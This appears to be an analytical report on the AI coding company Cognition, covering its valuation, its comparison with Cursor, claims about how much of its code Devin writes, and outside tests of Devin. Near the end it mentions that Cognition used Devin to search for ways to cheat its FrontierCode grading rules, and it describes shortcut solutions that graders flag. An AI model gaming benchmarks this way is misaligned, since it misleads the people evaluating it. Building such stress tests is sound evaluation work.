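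Cognition's margins may well have improved since then. Metered billing makes heavy users pay more, and the company can now send some work to its own models instead of paying a competitor for each request. But its own models cost money to train and run. Companies usually record training as research spending, which gross margin excludes, so a switch to in-house models could improve gross margin while total losses grew.

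In September 2025 Cognition said that its total net burn, the cash it had spent beyond what it took in, was under $20 million over its whole history. That was small for an AI company with $73 million in annualised revenue, and Komo's directory page *AI software engineering* still cites it as evidence that Cognition is unusually efficient with capital. By August 2026, a headline in The Information referred to "high cash burn". Both descriptions could be accurate for their dates, since the earlier figure came before Cognition took on Windsurf's costs and greatly expanded its model training. Cognition has not published an updated figure.

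Cognition raised over $1 billion in May, over $2 billion in September and over $3 billion in December. Dina reported that Zitron publicly asked why the company needed so much after Bloomberg reported in November that it was in talks to raise money at a $75 billion valuation. High spending is one possible reason, but the fundraising doesn't establish that, because Cognition could also be building a reserve for acquisitions or for a time when investors are less generous.

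Customer concentration, the share of revenue that comes from the largest customers, is also unknown. Cognition names many well-known clients but could still depend heavily on a few of them. If ten customers supplied half of a $1.4 billion run rate, they would pay an average of $70 million a year each, and losing three of them would cancel most of a month's growth. At least one customer, Nvidia, is also an investor. Dina points out that this makes the quality of the revenue harder to judge from outside, though there is nothing improper in it. Cognition has not disclosed how much Nvidia spends on Devin.

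## What the $26 billion price shows

The investors in the May round put more than $1 billion into Cognition, so the price is stronger evidence than a company's description of itself. But they were judging how much money Cognition might make, which depends on competitors and costs as well as on how good Devin is.

### From a 4% stake to a whole company

The $26 billion valuation applies the price paid in May for about 4% of the company to all its shares. The May investors probably hold preferred shares, which investors will pay more for than ordinary shares because their holders are paid first if the company is sold.

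To illustrate how much this can matter, suppose the May investors put in exactly $1 billion for 1/26 of the company, with a plain right to get it back first. In a few years, a buyer will take over Cognition, with an even chance that the price is $52 billion or $13 billion. At $52 billion, the investors' stake brings them $2 billion. At $13 billion, it would bring only $500 million as ordinary shares, so they take back their $1 billion instead. On average they receive $1.5 billion.

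An ordinary block of the same size also brings $2 billion in the good case, but only $480 million in the bad one, because the May investors have taken more than their proportional share. Its average is $1.24 billion. The average sale price of the company is $32.5 billion, so pricing every share like the May shares overstates the total:

(26 × $1.5 billion) ÷ $32.5 billion = 1.2

On these assumptions, the headline valuation is 20% too high, and about $21.7 billion would be a fairer figure for the whole company. The overstatement grows if bad outcomes become more likely or the investors have stronger rights. It shrinks if Cognition is more likely to list on a stock exchange, because preferred shares normally become ordinary shares when a company lists and lose their protection.

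In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) measured this effect in 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the share terms from legal filings, used a model to value each class of share separately, and compared the result with the reported figure. Reported post-money valuations averaged 48% above the model's fair value, and 14 were more than double it.

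The payments company Square provides a rough check on the model. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017) reports that investors had valued Square at $6 billion, while Gornall and Strebulaev's model gave $2.2 billion. Square went public in 2015 at $2.66 billion, excluding the money raised in the offering, which was much closer to the model's estimate. This is only one case, though, and the researchers published their estimate after the listing, so it wasn't a forecast.

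Dividing $26 billion by 1.48, which gives $17.6 billion, would be a poor way to estimate Cognition's value because the 48% is an average over companies whose terms differed widely. The overstatement depends on those terms, and the terms of the May shares are unknown. Someone with the full set of Cognition's Delaware filings could attempt a proper calculation, since the study relied on such documents.

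Even if all the shares had the same rights, the price of a small stake might be a poor guide to the value of the whole company. In a public market, investors who think a share is overpriced can sell it or bet against it. In a private funding round, sceptics mostly stay out, so the price reflects the views of the more optimistic investors. On the other hand, someone buying the whole company may pay extra for control.

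### Price and revenue since May

Cognition's revenue multiple has hardly changed over its three funding rounds of 2026. The multiple is the company's valuation divided by its run rate, which is its current revenue annualised.

| Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | over $1 billion | $26 billion | $492 million | 53 |
| September 2026 | over $2 billion | $48 billion | almost $900 million | 53 |
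| December 2026 | over $3 billion | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion | 56 |

The small rise in the ratio of valuation to revenue in December comes almost entirely from the new cash. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* that the $78 billion includes the money raised, which leaves about $75 billion for the company before the round. That is 56% more than September's $48 billion, and run-rate revenue also rose by about 56%.

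Dina took the flat multiple in September as evidence against a bubble. In a typical bubble, investors pay more and more for each dollar of revenue, but here they "paid the same multiple for twice the revenue". The article adds that 53 times revenue was extraordinary in both rounds.

The flat multiple is less reassuring than that argument suggests. A price of 53 times revenue already includes a great deal of expected growth, so the multiple should normally fall as some of that growth arrives. Suppose the May investors had fully expected revenue to reach $900 million by September and wanted a return of 25% a year. The company would then have been worth about $28 billion in September, or 31 times revenue. The September investors paid $48 billion, so they must have expected considerably more future revenue than the May investors did, or accepted a lower return. Both groups may also have used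 roughly the same multiple as a rule of thumb, in which case the steady ratio reflects how investors negotiate more than what Cognition is worth.

Cognition would need revenue of $2.6 billion, about 5.3 times its May run rate, to bring the $26 billion price down to a more ordinary 10 times revenue. At 12% a month, roughly the combined business's growth rate in the ten months before the round, that would take about 15 months, until August 2027. Cognition has grown faster than this since May, and its December run rate already puts the May price at under 19 times revenue.

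But reaching a multiple of 10 in this way would earn the May investors nothing, because the company's price would still be $26 billion. For them to double their money at that multiple, Cognition would need revenue of $5.2 billion. The multiple also doesn't account for costs. If Cognition kept 20% of its revenue as profit, a price of ten times revenue would still be 50 times profit.

For investors who bought at $78 billion, the price would equal ten times revenue only if Cognition's revenue reached $7.8 billion, more than five times what it reported in December.

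### The comparison with Cursor

Cursor, Anysphere's code editor, is the most useful comparison because SpaceX bought all of it. In April 2026, SpaceX announced a deal that let it either acquire Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). SpaceX had recently merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models.

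Two days later the research firm PitchBook published *SpaceX x Cursor*, a critical note on the deal in which Granda (2026) calculated that $60 billion was 30 times Cursor's run-rate revenue of $2 billion. Cursor had reportedly been raising money at $50 billion, or 25 times revenue, so SpaceX had offered a fifth more for control of the company. Granda called the multiple "rich but not irrational" for a coding tool that was selling well to large companies.

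Granda mainly criticized the buyer, arguing that xAI was consuming enormous amounts of capital with no clear route to matching Anthropic and OpenAI. Granda saw the deal as an admission of this, because SpaceX would not need to pay an outside team to train coding models on its computers if its own models were competitive. Granda described Cursor as the clear winner, since it would get either $60 billion or $10 billion and access to scarce computing power.

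Granda also expected SpaceX to buy Cursor only if the two companies trained a first-rate coding model together. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reports that they signed a binding all-stock agreement on 16 June. Grok 4.6, which Cursor called an early example of their joint work, came out almost two months later, on 12 August, two days before the purchase closed. SpaceX may have seen promising results internally before it signed. Fortune (2026) also reported that cancelling would have cost SpaceX $10 billion in breakup and service fees, which gave it another reason to go ahead.

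Cursor's revenue kept growing while the price stayed the same, so the multiple fell. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, puts it at about 23, using $2.6 billion of annualised revenue from business customers. Asplund, in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, an analysis for Sacra, gives total annualised revenue of $4 billion and a multiple of 15. The multiples may differ partly because Nordqvist's revenue figure leaves out individual subscribers.

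All of these multiples are far below Cognition's 53. At 30 times revenue, Cognition would have been worth about $14.8 billion in May, and at 15 times, about $7.4 billion. Faster growth doesn't obviously explain the difference, because by Asplund's figures Cursor's revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, faster than Cognition's combined business was growing before May. Investors may have thought a smaller company had more room to grow. They may also have expected Cognition to have better margins, since Asplund puts Cursor's gross margin at about minus 20%.

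The $60 billion is hard to interpret because SpaceX paid in shares. Granda told Fortune (2026) that "the higher the stock runs, the cheaper the deal feels". Morningstar's *SpaceX*, a note on the June decision, estimated a fair value of $62 for a share that traded at about $138 in August. On that estimate, Cursor's owners received shares worth about $27 billion, or around ten times Cursor's business revenue. This is one firm's opinion, and investors disagreed with it. But if SpaceX's shares were overpriced, the purchase does little to justify high prices for other AI coding companies, including Cognition.

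### The argument over independence

Cognition's price also depends on whether it can prosper among much larger companies. In its September funding post, Cognition said one reason to stay independent was the freedom to combine models from several suppliers. According to The Next Web, Wu argued in May that Cognition's value lies in the agent, the software that plans and carries out the work, rather than in the underlying model. If several suppliers offer similar models, they have to compete on price, and Cognition can buy from whichever is best or cheapest.

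The Next Web described this as a bet that Anthropic and OpenAI would not build equally good agents and undercut their own customers. Both companies were already selling coding agents. Asplund reports that Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 while it was a major supplier to Cursor. Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualised revenue late that year and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026. OpenAI's Codex reached $1 billion in January. Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority.

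The figures for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor ($2 billion in April) and Cognition ($492 million in May) add up to about $6 billion, of which Cognition has 8%. Its true market share was probably smaller, because the Claude Code and Codex figures were several months old by May and the total leaves out other competitors. Some large companies also buy directly from the model makers. According to The Next Web, Salesforce expected to spend $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026, mostly for coding. That is about 60% of Cognition's run rate in May.

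A company that supplies its competitors also has an advantage on price. Suppose Anthropic spends $60 to provide a month of heavy model use and charges other companies $100 for it. Anthropic can sell its own agent for $80 and still make $20, while a competitor that matches the price loses $20 before paying for anything else. These numbers are invented, but Cursor's negative margin is what you would expect in that position. Cognition can reduce the problem by sending routine steps to cheaper models and training its own, but this helps less when customers insist on the most expensive model for the whole task.

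On access to models, both sides of the dispute can cite Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf. Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to its models in 2025, which supports the critics because it showed how quickly a model maker can withdraw an essential input. But relations recovered once Cognition, rather than OpenAI, was the buyer, so remaining independent seems to help a company keep its access to rival models.

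Granda considered the freedom to use any model Cursor's strongest protection against competitors, and warned that SpaceX, its buyer, would presumably push users towards Grok and might drive some away. Nordqvist notes that when the purchase closed, the companies had not disclosed whether Cursor would keep the same access to competing models. If it loses that access, customers who want a choice of models will have one fewer product to choose from, which should help Cognition. The loss would also confirm how much these products depend on their model suppliers' decisions.

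Cognition has so far kept growing despite competition from its suppliers. Its run rate nearly tripled between May and December, while Claude Code and Codex were both on sale. That is evidence against the strongest version of the criticism, that model makers will quickly push agent companies out. It doesn't settle the longer-term question, because a company in a market growing this fast can lose share and still increase its sales.

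### The reported approach by SpaceX

Within a week of SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had also approached Cognition about an acquisition and that Cognition had not engaged. According to The Next Web's *Five days after buying Cursor for $60bn, SpaceX tried to buy Cognition*, Bloomberg also reported that the two companies were still discussing working together, possibly with Cognition using SpaceX's computers. SpaceX was reportedly as interested in Cognition's success in selling to businesses as in its technology.

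Wu denied the report on X the same day, writing that Cognition was not for sale and that "we haven't been talking". Benzinga's *Elon Musk Denies SpaceX Sought to Buy AI Startup Cognition* reports that Musk called Wu's statement accurate and said the companies had discussed only making sure that Grok worked well for Cognition's needs.

The accounts are partly compatible, since Wu could truthfully say there had been no talks if SpaceX made an approach and Cognition ignored it. But Wu also rejected the report, and Musk's description is inconsistent with both a takeover approach and discussions about computing capacity. Later articles that mention the approach add no new evidence for it. Bloomberg may have had good sources, but both people who would have had to agree to a deal have denied the report, and whether SpaceX made an approach remains unresolved.

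We can infer little about Cognition's value from the report, because neither The Next Web nor Benzinga mentions an offer price. Raising money from investors lets Cognition avoid selling itself, which is what Wu meant by independence in May, but it still leaves the company dependent on its suppliers. The Next Web pointed out that if Cognition did rent SpaceX's computers, it would depend on the company that had reportedly tried to buy it.

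### What the September and December rounds add

In September, Cognition raised money at a valuation of $48 billion, up from $26 billion in May. Andreessen Horowitz and Accel, two large venture capital firms that had not invested in Cognition before, led the round. Investors of this size normally see a company's accounts and customer contracts before they commit, so their decision is some evidence that the revenue figures were accurate, though neither firm has published what it saw.

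The December round involved less judgement from new investors. Cognition names Founders Fund, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures and Avenir as lead investors, and all except Khosla were already on its September list. In November, Dina cited a Bloomberg report that most of the interest was coming from existing backers. Stanciuc reports that Avenir alone has now put in about $1 billion. Existing investors know the company well, but they also benefit when a new round raises the value of their shares. Against that benefit, they had to put in more money at the higher price.

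It is less clear whether customers are also shareholders. Dina included Nvidia, a customer, in the September round, but Cognition's own list of 38 investors does not. Nvidia may have invested through another fund or gone unnamed.

If the September valuation also included the new money, a $1 billion stake bought in May would be worth about $2.8 billion on paper in December, after allowing for the shares Cognition sold in between. This assumes that all the shares have equal value, the same assumption that makes the headline valuations doubtful. The May investors would also have to find a buyer at that price.

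The later prices don't independently measure what Cognition was worth in May, because all three rounds relied on revenue figures from the company and took place while investors were eager to own AI coding businesses. If that eagerness inflated the first price, it could have inflated the next two. Revenue growth supports the May price better than the later valuations do, because investors who paid 53 times revenue needed very fast growth and got it for the first six months.

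A stock market listing would be a harder test of the price, because Cognition would have to publish audited accounts, preferred shares would normally convert to ordinary ones, and shareholders who thought the price too high could sell.

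## How much of Cognition's own code Devin writes

Cognition claimed in May that Devin commits 89% of its engineers' code and local agents commit the rest, which would leave none written by hand. Wu seems to mean this literally. Lonsdale summarises a 2026 interview in *Scott Wu & Russell Kaplan on the New Era of Software Abundance*, in which Wu said that Cognition's engineers no longer write code.

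The 89% is therefore the share of AI-written code that comes from Devin, Cognition's cloud agent, rather than from its local agents. It doesn't compare AI with people. If every engineer switched from Devin to a local agent, the figure would fall to zero even though AI would still be writing all the code.

### Commits, pull requests and lines

On the day of the announcement, Cognition (2026) wrote in a post on X that Devin was responsible for 89% of the company's pull requests, the same figure it gave for commits. A pull request can contain several commits, so the two shares would normally differ. They would match if Cognition uses squash merging, a common option that turns each merged pull request into a single commit in the project's history. Or Cognition may have treated the two terms as interchangeable.

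The Decoder used a third unit in its caption to a company chart, which has Devin's share of Cognition's "codebase" rising from 13% in December 2025 to 89% in May 2026. The chart almost certainly shows Devin's share of new code. A codebase includes all the old code still in use, so the caption is very unlikely to be literally true. Suppose Devin had written 13 of every 100 lines by December and the other 87 stayed in place. For those 87 to make up only 11% of the total by May, the codebase would have to grow to about 790 lines, nearly eight times its earlier size.

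A small difference in method would explain why Wu's figure of more than 90%, which The Next Web reported the same week, is higher than the 89%. Devin's share was rising, so it could have passed 90% in the latest week while averaging 89% over a month. Wu may also have meant lines of code rather than commits. If Devin's commits averaged 25 lines and the local agents' averaged 20, then 89% of commits would be 91% of lines. Or Wu may have rounded up in conversation.

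The choice of unit can make a much bigger difference than that. Suppose Devin makes 890 commits of 20 lines each and local agents make 110 commits of 200 lines each. Devin then has 89% of the commits but only 17,800 of the 39,800 lines, or about 45%. This could happen if engineers gave Devin many small fixes and built large features with local agents in the editor, where they can watch each change. It is also plausible that Devin's commits are the larger ones, since a cloud agent suits long jobs that run unattended. Cognition has not published the average size of either kind of commit.

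When output is measured in lines of code, an agent that copies a function into ten files gets ten times as much credit as one that writes it once and reuses it, although most programmers would prefer the second result.

### How the share changed from 2025 to May 2026

| Date | Devin's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, before the Windsurf purchase | 25% | Pull requests |
| December 2025 | 13% | "Codebase", probably new code |
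| January 2026 | 16% | Commits in "all Devin repos" |
| March 2026 | 80% | Commits in "all Devin repos" |
| May 2026 | 89% | Code that engineers commit, or pull requests |

The first figure comes from *Inside Devin*, a Lenny's Newsletter podcast interview in which Wu also said that Devin was on track to produce half of the company's pull requests by the end of 2025. Cognition then had 15 engineers, each working with about five Devins, so the interview must predate the purchase of Windsurf in July. The January and March figures come from *The Age of Async Agents*, a Latent Space podcast episode with Walden Yan in which the host read them from a company chart. "Repos" are repositories, which hold a project's code and its history.

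Wu's forecast seems to have missed its deadline but come true within the next three months. Devin's share appears to fall from 25% to 13% during 2025, but this may be because the first figure counts pull requests and the second counts commits. On public projects, Devin's pull requests contain an average of 1.2 commits, according to Amplifying's *Devin*, a page that tracks the agent's visible activity. If the same average held at Cognition and Devin opened 25 of every 100 pull requests, those 25 would contain 30 commits. The other 75 would need to average 2.7 commits each for Devin's share of commits to be 13%, which is quite possible. If Devin had opened half of all pull requests, the others would have needed about eight commits each, so it is more likely that Devin was well short of half.

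Windsurf's staff may also have diluted the share. If the original team still used Devin for a quarter of its pull requests, and the newcomers submitted just as many without using it, the combined share would be 12.5%. However, the January figure is almost as low, and it covers "all Devin repos", which may leave out Windsurf's code. So dilution is probably not the whole explanation.

Better models are a more likely cause of the jump from 16% to 80% than a new counting method, which is unlikely because both figures come from the same chart. Cole Murray, who built a free alternative to Devin and appeared alongside Yan, dated the change to December 2025. He said that with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, an agent could take a good written specification to a finished pull request with little help. Local agents could use those models too, so the models alone don't explain why work moved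 to the cloud. Yan attributed the move to people having less reason to watch an agent in an editor once they found they could leave it alone.

Cognition also changed the product during the same months. Early in 2026 it released Devin 2.2, which it called "the most important update to Devin since launch". On 15 April it announced an option to hand work from Windsurf to Devin, so this could have contributed only to the last nine percentage points, from 80% to 89%. Working habits probably changed too. One chapter of Lonsdale's interview is titled "Never sleep while Devin is idling". Cognition has published nothing that separates the effects of the models, the product and the company's working culture.

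Cognition did not update the share in its September funding post or in December. A newer figure would be hard to compare with the old one because the Devin name has covered local agents since June.

### How projects record who wrote the code

Git, the system most programmers use to store a project's history, attaches two names to each commit. The author is whoever wrote the change, and the committer is whoever saved it to the history. Cognition lets customers choose among six ways of filling in those names when Devin writes the change.

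| Setting | Author | Committer |
|---|---|---|
| Devin only | Devin | Devin |
| Co-authored (Devin + you) | Both | Devin |
| You as author, Devin as committer | User | Devin |
| Devin as author, you as committer | Devin | User |
| Co-authored (you + Devin) | Both | User |
| You only | User | User |

If six engineers each used a different setting and each had Devin make 100 commits, Devin would be the committer on 300 of the 600 and an author on 400. It would appear in at least one of those roles on 500, and the other 100 would look exactly like human work. By default, each person chooses their own setting, so a company could have such a mixture without intending to. Cognition has not said which settings its own engineers use, or whether it counts commits by author, by committer or by either.

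Pull requests can have the same problem, since an administrator can have Devin open them under the name of the engineer who requested them. Amplifying still considers them the better measure of Devin's work on public projects, because many of the commits inside Devin's pull requests carry the developer's name. It counted about 161,000 public pull requests that Devin opened, but warns that the labels crediting Devin are unverified declarations and don't prove it was the only author. Outsiders also can't repeat the count on a company's private code.

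Devin can also get too much credit. Suppose it opens a pull request with two commits, and an engineer adds eight more to correct them. Squash merging combines the ten commits into one and usually lists whoever opened the pull request as the author, so a count by author would credit Devin with the whole commit. Confusion over which name would appear led GitHub to start showing the author before the merge, as *Git commit author shown when squash merging a pull request* (2022) explains.

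One way to share credit for a commit is to add a co-author label, a line at the end of the commit message that names another contributor. GitHub's *Commit together with co-authors* (2018) says that every author named this way gets credit. The label doesn't record how much each contributor wrote, so an engineer who fixed one typo counts as much as an agent that wrote 300 lines. If a company gives each contributor full credit for every shared commit, the human and AI shares can add up to more than 100%.

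Labels also depend on each tool's default settings. The software consultancy SSW notes that Claude Code and OpenCode add themselves as co-authors automatically, while GitHub Copilot and Cursor need manual setup. A comparison based on labels would therefore make the first two look more productive, even if all four wrote the same amount of code.

Platforms can also change how they give credit. Until June 2026, GitHub's automatic release notes named only Copilot as the author of a pull request that Copilot had opened. They now name the developer who asked for the work, "with" Copilot, according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026). A count of names in those notes would have shown human involvement rising that month even though the work had not changed.

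Cognition supports a more detailed method, Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), which is a draft standard for recording where each range of lines in a file came from. It labels each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can add the model's name and a link to the conversation that produced the code. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a short assessment by a technology consultancy, explains that the standard is needed because Git's usual tool for tracing a line can find the change that last touched it, but not whether a person, an AI or both made that change.

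Agent Trace would solve the problem of commits varying in size, because it counts lines directly. But if an engineer rewrites half of a function that Devin wrote, the label is "mixed", with no indication of how much each contributed. The standard also lets each company decide how to store the records and what to do when programmers merge or rearrange the project's history, so two companies could follow it and still get different totals from the same code.

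The user's prompts can also be hard to record. The *Devin* guide for Git AI, another attribution tool, says that the tool can mark Devin's commits as AI-written but cannot yet capture the prompts, because Devin does not give it access to them. The prompt may be the engineer's main contribution to code that Devin commits.

### Similar claims at Anthropic and OpenAI

Nolan (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had written no code by hand for more than two months and said that AI wrote 100% of his code. Nolan makes the same claim about engineers at OpenAI. The 100% figure isn't comparable with Cognition's 89%, because Cherny was counting code from any AI. By that definition, Cognition's share in May was also 100%.

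Cherny's claim also covers only one person's work, while Cognition's figure covers all its engineers. Cherny leads the development of a coding agent, so he has more reason than most to use it for everything, and his share is weak evidence about the rest of the company. His dates are more useful, because they support the view that better models drove much of Devin's rise at Cognition. Two months before the end of January is late November, close to when Murray noticed the change in what agents could do.

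### What engineers still contribute

In February 2026 Cognition said that it routinely gives Devin tasks and reviews Devin's pull requests, but the 89% figure counts neither. If an engineer spent a morning working out why customers abandon a sign-up page, wrote two sentences to Devin and spent ten minutes checking the result, the commit history would show one commit by Devin.

Yan told Latent Space that Cognition had experimented with building whole products by letting agents merge their own code without human review. As of December, this worked for about two weeks. By then a single button might exist in ten places with slight variations, so changing its colour meant finding all ten, and the team decided it had to review the code. During those two weeks, the AI share of commits would have been close to 100%.

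Human expertise can also matter more than a count of commits or lines of code would show. Yan said that several teams building their own agents found that searching through files was very slow. They responded by building a special search index, and Yan assumed that some of them had relied on AI for advice. Cognition's infrastructure engineers found that the machines were fetching files over a network each time, and replaced the file system.

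The share also doesn't measure how much of the code survived. If Devin writes a feature on Monday and replaces it on Thursday, both versions count. Cognition has not published the proportion of Devin's lines still in use after, say, three months, which would be useful alongside the same figure for local agents.

### Whether more software shipped

Yan gave one clue about total output. Merged pull requests at Cognition had grown sevenfold in two or three months, Yan said, while the number of engineers rose by about 10%. The episode's notes describe these as Devin's pull requests. Combining that with the rise in Devin's share from 16% to 80% gives a rough estimate of the change in everyone's output:

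| | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | 16 | 112 |
| Everyone and everything else | 84 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 140 |

On this estimate, total output grew by 40%, or about 27% per engineer. Devin's output grew by 96 units, but 56 of them replaced work that people had done by hand or with other agents. The estimate mixes pull requests with commits, and Yan wasn't sure of the dates. Yan's remark could also mean that all merged pull requests grew sevenfold, in which case output per engineer rose more than sixfold. Either way, the rise in Devin's share from 16% to 80% doesn't mean the company produced five times as much.

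More pull requests may not mean more useful software, either. In a post introducing a code review feature, Cognition cites 2025 data from the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests than teams that used it little, and their average pull request was 154% bigger. If both figures cover the same pull requests, the heavy users merged about five times as much changed code (1.98 × 2.54). Yet they completed only 21% more tasks. Their pull requests took 91% longer to review, and standard measures of how quickly and reliably teams deliver software did not improve.

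These figures are limited evidence about Cognition. Teams that choose to use AI heavily may differ from other teams in ways that affect the results. The data also predates most of the improvement that Murray and Yan described, and Cognition cited it to promote a remedy for slow reviews. Even so, the data is a good reason not to treat a high share of commits as a measure of productivity. Cognition says Devin has "dramatically accelerated our product roadmap" and lists several features it helped build, including Devin Review and scheduled sessions. The company released those features, but it has not shown how long they would have taken without Devin.

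### Cognition as a user of its own product

Cognition's engineers have several advantages over a typical customer. They know which tasks Devin handles well, and they can change it if it keeps failing at something. They also have less reason to worry about the bill. The Latent Space host told Yan that Cognition had an "unlimited budget", while Murray said that other companies commonly spend $1,000 to $5,000 per engineer, without giving a period. Cognition wrote that a feature it added "massively increased our internal token spend" but left far fewer bugs in its pull requests. A customer would have to decide whether that improvement was worth the extra cost.

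Cognition's code also differs from that of older companies. Cognition is a young company, and Yan said it had reworked many of its core components so that an agent can run and test them without connecting to live services. According to Yan, older companies usually have more to change before agents can do this, and some of their systems predate the tools that make it easy. A bank with thirty-year-old software would probably need to do much of that work before Devin could commit close to 89% of its code.

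## Tests of Devin and studies of its public code

Outsiders cannot check Cognition's internal commit counts, but they have tested Devin on tasks and studied the pull requests it opens on public projects. The first trials went badly. In the best documented one, published in January 2025, Devin completed 3 of 20 tasks. During 2025, the maintainers of public projects, who decide what goes into them, merged a little over half of Devin's pull requests.

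### SWE-bench and the launch demonstration

Cognition launched Devin in March 2024 with a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench. The full test has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects, 850 of them from the web framework Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). A system gets credit for a problem if its code changes pass tests it has not seen. Devin attempted 570 problems, a quarter of the total, and solved roughly 80. The margin of error on this sample is about three percentage points, far too small to explain Devin's lead over earlier systems.

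One of Cognition's launch videos appeared to show Devin completing the paid job from Upwork. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports that Carl Brown, a veteran developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, disputed the video in April 2024. He concluded that "Devin didn't complete the advertised task" and had spent its time fixing errors in code it had written itself. The person who had posted the job then released a video supporting Brown. Even an accurate video of one task chosen by the company could not show how often Devin succeeds.

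### The first outside trials

Devin went on sale in December 2024, and customers could then choose the tasks themselves. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes how an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI subscribed on the first day and gave Devin ten jobs on the company's chat application. Devin fully succeeded at the simplest job, a stand-in database client for tests, and partly succeeded at one other. The ten attempts cost $212.

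A team at the research lab Answer.AI ran a larger, month-long trial and published every task in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). The team counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. (TweakTown's 85% failure rate counts the inconclusive results as failures. The 14 failures alone are 70% of the 20 tasks.) Devin copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet and built a tracker for the positions of Jupiter and Saturn, which one tester requested entirely by phone. It also wrote useful research notes on building a chat bot.

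The failures often took more time than they should have. The testers asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that does not allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that Railway does not have. One tester spent several hours guiding Devin through building a feature that compares user input with a database, then gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes. Johno Whitaker, another member of the team, concluded that the tasks Devin could do were "so small and well-defined that I may as well do them myself".

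The team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. Its task list suggests a possible one, because all three successes were new projects or research and none of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded. This may be luck, since three successes placed at random among the 20 tasks would all fall outside those nine about one time in seven. The success rate is also uncertain, because a tool with a true rate anywhere between about 5% and 36% could plausibly succeed on 3 of 20 tasks.

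The Liquid AI engineer was more positive by April 2025. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the engineer compared Devin to having three to five interns and called $500 a month a good investment, even for personal projects. But the engineer still found that AI tools failed when tasks became slightly more complex, and even at routine jobs such as upgrading a code-checking tool. Devin may have improved over those months, or the engineer may have learned which tasks to give it.

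These trials tested versions of Devin that ran on the models available at the time, so they are poor evidence about the product Cognition was selling when it raised money in May 2026. A more recent trial was no more encouraging. *I Gave Devin 10 Real Tasks. It Completed 3* (West, 2026) describes two weeks of giving Devin items from a real work backlog. The result is weak evidence because it comes from one blogger and ten tasks, and it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

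### FrontierCode and scores for Devin itself

Better models have made the 13.86% score obsolete. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 the best systems were solving more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the test that people had checked for faulty problems. The two scores come from different sets of problems, but a gap that wide reflects real progress.

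Passing the tests also doesn't mean that a solution is good enough to merge. The evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers to judge solutions that agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. An agent that scores 60% might therefore produce a mergeable change for only about 30% of the problems. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

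Cognition built its own test, FrontierCode, around this difference. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. For each task, the maintainer lists "blockers", which are faults that would stop a merge, and less important points of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution earns a weighted share of the marks.

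Some blockers concern more than whether the program works. The grading software runs the agent's new tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there does not detect the problem. It also checks whether the agent changed files unnecessarily. In one task, the agent had to send every warning through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the maintainer counted this as a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

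Cognition reports scores for the hardest 50 tasks, the hardest 100 and all 150. Since each set contains the one before, simple subtraction gives approximate scores for each third of the test:

| Model | Easiest 50 tasks | Middle 50 | Hardest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 55% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79% | 28% | 4% |

The headline figure in June 2026 was the 13% in the last column, which made the best model look much weaker than it was on most of the tasks. If Cognition ranked the tasks by how well models did, some of the steep fall comes from the ranking. The calculation also assumes that each model did best at the same reasoning setting in all three sets.

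These are scores for models, and a model can do better or worse depending on the harness around it. To avoid this problem in their own comparisons, the organisers of SWE-bench run every model through the same small agent program, so their results don't measure Devin. The closest thing to a current test of Devin is a later edition of Cognition's benchmark, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes as a test of coding agents that each work alone on a real issue. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, a page that collects published scores, includes an October 2026 result for Cognition's SWE-2 model running inside Devin. That score seems to be just below one of about 50 out of 100 for OpenAI's Codex software.

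Cognition ran that evaluation on its own product, using its own test and model. Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private so that models cannot learn the answers in training, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the work. The company also used Devin to look for ways of cheating the grading rules. The rules may therefore catch Devin's habits better than other agents', which would count against Devin if it had any effect on the results.

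FrontierCode 2.0 followed on 27 October 2026 and still grades whether a maintainer would merge the change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. This score is for a model, not Devin, and it isn't directly comparable to the October score of about 50 because the two come from different editions of the benchmark.

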